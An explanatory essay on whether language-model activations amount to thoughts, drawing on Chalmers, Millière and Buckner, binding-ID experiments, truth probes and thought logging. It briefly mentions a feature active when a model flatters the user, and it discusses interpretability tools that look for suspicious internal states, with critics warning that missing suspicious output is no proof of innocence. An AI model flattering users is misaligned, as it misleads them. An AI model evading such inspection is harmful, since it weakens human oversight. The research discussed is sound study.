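*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) counts Smolensky's proposal among several answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge and finds it generally unclear whether these answers succeed. Chater and Oaksford objected in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990) that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked many attempts to build structure into networks.

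A language model can't use the method in its full form, because the vectors become too large. With 768 numbers for each word and each role, a sentence would take 589,824. A model could instead multiply the vector for "dog" by one fixed matrix for the biter and the vector for "man" by another for the one bitten, and add the results. The sum would still have 768 numbers, but the parts would interfere with each other, as features in superposition do.

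### How language models meet the requirements

Language models reuse representations. A single swap of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Swaps of number words failed, though, so models may not reuse representations for every kind of concept.

Direct tests of combination examine binding, the way a model keeps track of which property belongs to which object. After reading "Greg lives in Italy and Anna lives in Peru", a model might have active features for two people and two countries, but a list of these features doesn't show who lives where. Millière and Buckner report that Feng and Steinhardt found a mechanism for binding in 2023, in which the model adds the same extra vector, a "binding ID", to a name and to the property that goes with it.

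As a simplified example, suppose two entries of each activation are reserved for these IDs. Greg and Italy have (1, 0) there, and Anna and Peru have (0, 1). An attention head can find Greg's country by taking the dot product of his ID with each country's ID, which is 1 for Italy and 0 for Peru.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes how Feng and colleagues then used the IDs to read whole statements from activations. One probe finds the names, another finds the countries, and a third matches each name to its country. The output is a statement such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The researchers still have to decide in advance what kinds of statement to look for.

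The name and the country stay at different token positions and the ID links them, whereas in Smolensky's scheme a single vector contains the whole statement. The experiment with family trees is also consistent with this, since Eve became Alice's daughter when researchers moved Eve's vectors into Beth's place.

The best evidence for processes that respond to structure comes from a transformer trained on simple programs. In such a program, *a* might be 7, *b* might be *a* and *c* might be *b*, and the model has to give the value of *c*. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that the model's attention heads passed information along the chain regardless of which variables and values the program used. Earlier in training, the model had relied on shortcuts tied to particular content.

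Results for models trained on ordinary text are more mixed. Millière and Buckner cite a study that found a general mechanism for syllogisms, which other parts of the model could override when the conclusion conflicted with what the model had learned about the world. People are similarly biased and accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion, so this bias alone can't disqualify models without also disqualifying people.

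Transformers trained on artificial languages almost always handled familiar words in new places, but they failed almost completely on sentences nested more deeply than those in their training data. Later work traced part of this failure to quirks in how the tests wrote down meanings, and performance improved significantly once researchers removed those quirks.

Facts stored in a model's weights can also lack the structure of a sentence. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model called GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Anyone who had stored the fact as a sentence could use it in both directions.

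Activations therefore meet Fodor's requirements in some tasks and not in others. Some of what models do doesn't resemble language at all. When Claude compares the length of a line of text with its maximum width, it rotates one curve onto another, which is more like using a slide rule than forming a sentence. Activations that don't work like sentences can still represent the world. Chalmers points out that a mouse's internal map of places can be right or wrong, even though it isn't made of sentences.

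### A code without speakers

Fodor's language of thought has only one user, but most people use "language" to mean something speakers share. Chalmers notes that "+" means addition because of how a community uses it. Activations have no such community. Earlier layers produce patterns that later layers use, and training adjusts both together. If training had produced a different direction for "dog", the later layers would have adapted to it. The English word is just as arbitrary, but a person who calls cats "dogs" is wrong by other speakers' standards.

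Activations can have meaning without conventions. According to Chalmers, most theories of mental content rely on information, use or both. On these theories, a state represents dogs because it normally occurs when there are dogs, or because it leads to behaviour appropriate to dogs. Researchers can test for information with probes and for use with interventions.

Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose a model writes "The key are", a probe finds "plural" in the activation for the subject, and changing this to "singular" corrects the verb. This would be good evidence that the activation misrepresented the subject. The standard for being wrong comes from the job training selected the activation to do, rather than from other speakers.

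Some philosophers whom Millière and Buckner discuss argue that the words a model writes refer to things in the world because the people who wrote the training text used them to refer to those things. No one used Claude's activation patterns before Claude did, so the patterns can't inherit a meaning in this way.

Copies of a model can use each other's vectors only because they have the same weights, which makes them less like a community of speakers than they may appear. *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023) describes a system that comes closer to a shared language. One small network fills in missing squares on a board that contains simple objects. A second network turns the first one's activations into a short sequence of symbols from a limited vocabulary, and the first must rebuild the board from the symbols alone.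 After training, most symbols each corresponded to one feature of the boards, and people could use them to steer the first network. This code has a vocabulary and passes between two networks, whereas ordinary activations pass only between the layers of one.

### What the word "numbers" leaves open

To "think in numbers" could mean thinking about numbers or having states that consist of numbers. Both are true when Claude adds 36 and 59, but only the second is true when it plans a rhyme with "rabbit".

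The numerical format can't be what makes a code unreadable. A recording of brain activity, like a stored photograph, is a list of numbers. An electrode measures a voltage many times a second, and a computer stores the measurements, but no one concludes that the patient was thinking in numbers. The recording only describes the brain, while a language model calculates with its numbers. But the chip that runs the model also works with voltages, and an exact computer simulation of a brain would calculate with numbers too.

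One obstacle is the number of labels. At about 300 active features per token, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 300,000 labels in a single layer. That is more than anyone would want to read, but a program can search and summarise them.

Models may also use concepts for which people have no names. Chalmers expects that some contents will need new notation, which may capture them only imperfectly. But a missing word doesn't always prevent understanding. The curve that Claude uses to count characters has no everyday name, but geometry describes it well.

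The most basic obstacle is that an activation's meaning depends on how later layers use it. The vector (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) means "dog bites man" only in a network with the right vectors for the two roles. In a network with those two vectors swapped, the same four numbers would mean "man bites dog". A reader cannot tell from the numbers alone which meaning is correct. Someone who also has the weights can find out by running the later layers, but in a real model the response of those layers may also depend on the rest of the text.

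### From concepts to thoughts

Even a complete list of the concepts in an activation would not show what the model thinks. In Chalmers's example, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the full statement, or proposition, still isn't enough, because the system might believe it, want it to be true or suppose it for the sake of argument. Philosophers call believing, wanting and supposing propositional attitudes, and Chalmers proposes that interpretability research should aim to identify a system's attitudes.

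Chalmers calls the goal thought logging, in which a program would record a model's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, 80% confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, and then the goal of making that move. He distinguishes active judgments, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights. Extended logs would add the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it. Without these, a model that reaches the answer "Austin" by first identifying Texas and one that has memorised the answer could have the same log entry.

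Existing methods provide only parts of such a log. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and some of their features may not represent concepts at all. A feature that is active when a model flatters the user could represent the idea of flattery, or it could just be part of what makes the model flatter people. Probes can detect propositions, but someone has to choose the propositions and know which are true.

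Choosing true examples doesn't guarantee that a probe detects truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that some probes trained on true and false statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, cite later work that may explain why. It found one direction for truth in general and another that also depends on whether the statement contains a negation. This invented example shows how a probe that adds up the two readings would go wrong:

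| Statement | General direction | Negation-dependent direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, without "not" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| False, without "not" | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| True, with "not" | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| False, with "not" | −1 | 2 | 1 |

If a positive sum counts as "true", the probe classifies every statement without "not" correctly and every statement with "not" incorrectly. A probe that uses only the general direction classifies all four statements correctly.

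Friedman and Duede object that even a perfect truth probe would not identify beliefs, because a model may accept a claim without believing it. A lawyer, for example, may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief should follow the evidence and stay the same across situations. Telling them apart requires varying the situation and watching what the model does, and they doubt that current probes can replace such tests. A thought log therefore can't rest on activations from a narrow set of prompts. The objection doesn't refute Chalmers, since he also wants evidence about how a system uses its states.

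Another objection is that only beings with minds can have beliefs or desires. Chalmers avoids it by widening the terms to "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In his view, a thermostat plausibly has them because it represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. This makes the project easier to defend but weakens its conclusions, because if a thermostat can have such attitudes, finding them in Claude doesn't show that Claude thinks in the sense most people mean.

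### Whether to call activations thoughts

People can hardly explain each other's behaviour without referring to beliefs and goals, and Chalmers expects the same to be true of AI systems. People might be able to predict what a model does from a description of every multiplication, but the description wouldn't give them a reason they can understand, and it would miss patterns that different calculations share. He argues that if an activation carries information about a situation and guides the model's response to it, calling it a judgment, at least in the generalized sense, helps explain what the model does.

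Cappelen and Dever, whom Millière and Buckner discuss, go further and attribute beliefs and intentions to models because models answer questions. But their argument is based on conversation, and activations have no special role in it. DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that if we attribute mental states to whatever people can interpret in mental terms, we attribute them to too many artificial systems.

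Šekrst and Geld argue against calling activations thoughts. They point out that news reports took the word from Anthropic's announcement and described the company's translation tool as revealing what models really think. They fear that regulators will treat its output as testimony, or a lack of suspicious output as proof of innocence. They also argue that the experiments don't distinguish thoughts from other internal states. In the experiment that changed "rewarded" to "penalized", the edited state could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. All three would respond to the edit in the same way.

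Chalmers could accept this last point, since he too wants to know which attitude a state involves. But the word "thoughts" also implies that each activation contains a thought, and the binding experiments make this doubtful. To represent that Greg lives in Italy, the model needs at least two activations, one at "Greg" and one at "Italy", and a later step that matches their IDs. Each activation may also carry information about grammar, the topic and plans for the next line. A single activation can therefore hold only part of one thought, along with parts of several others.
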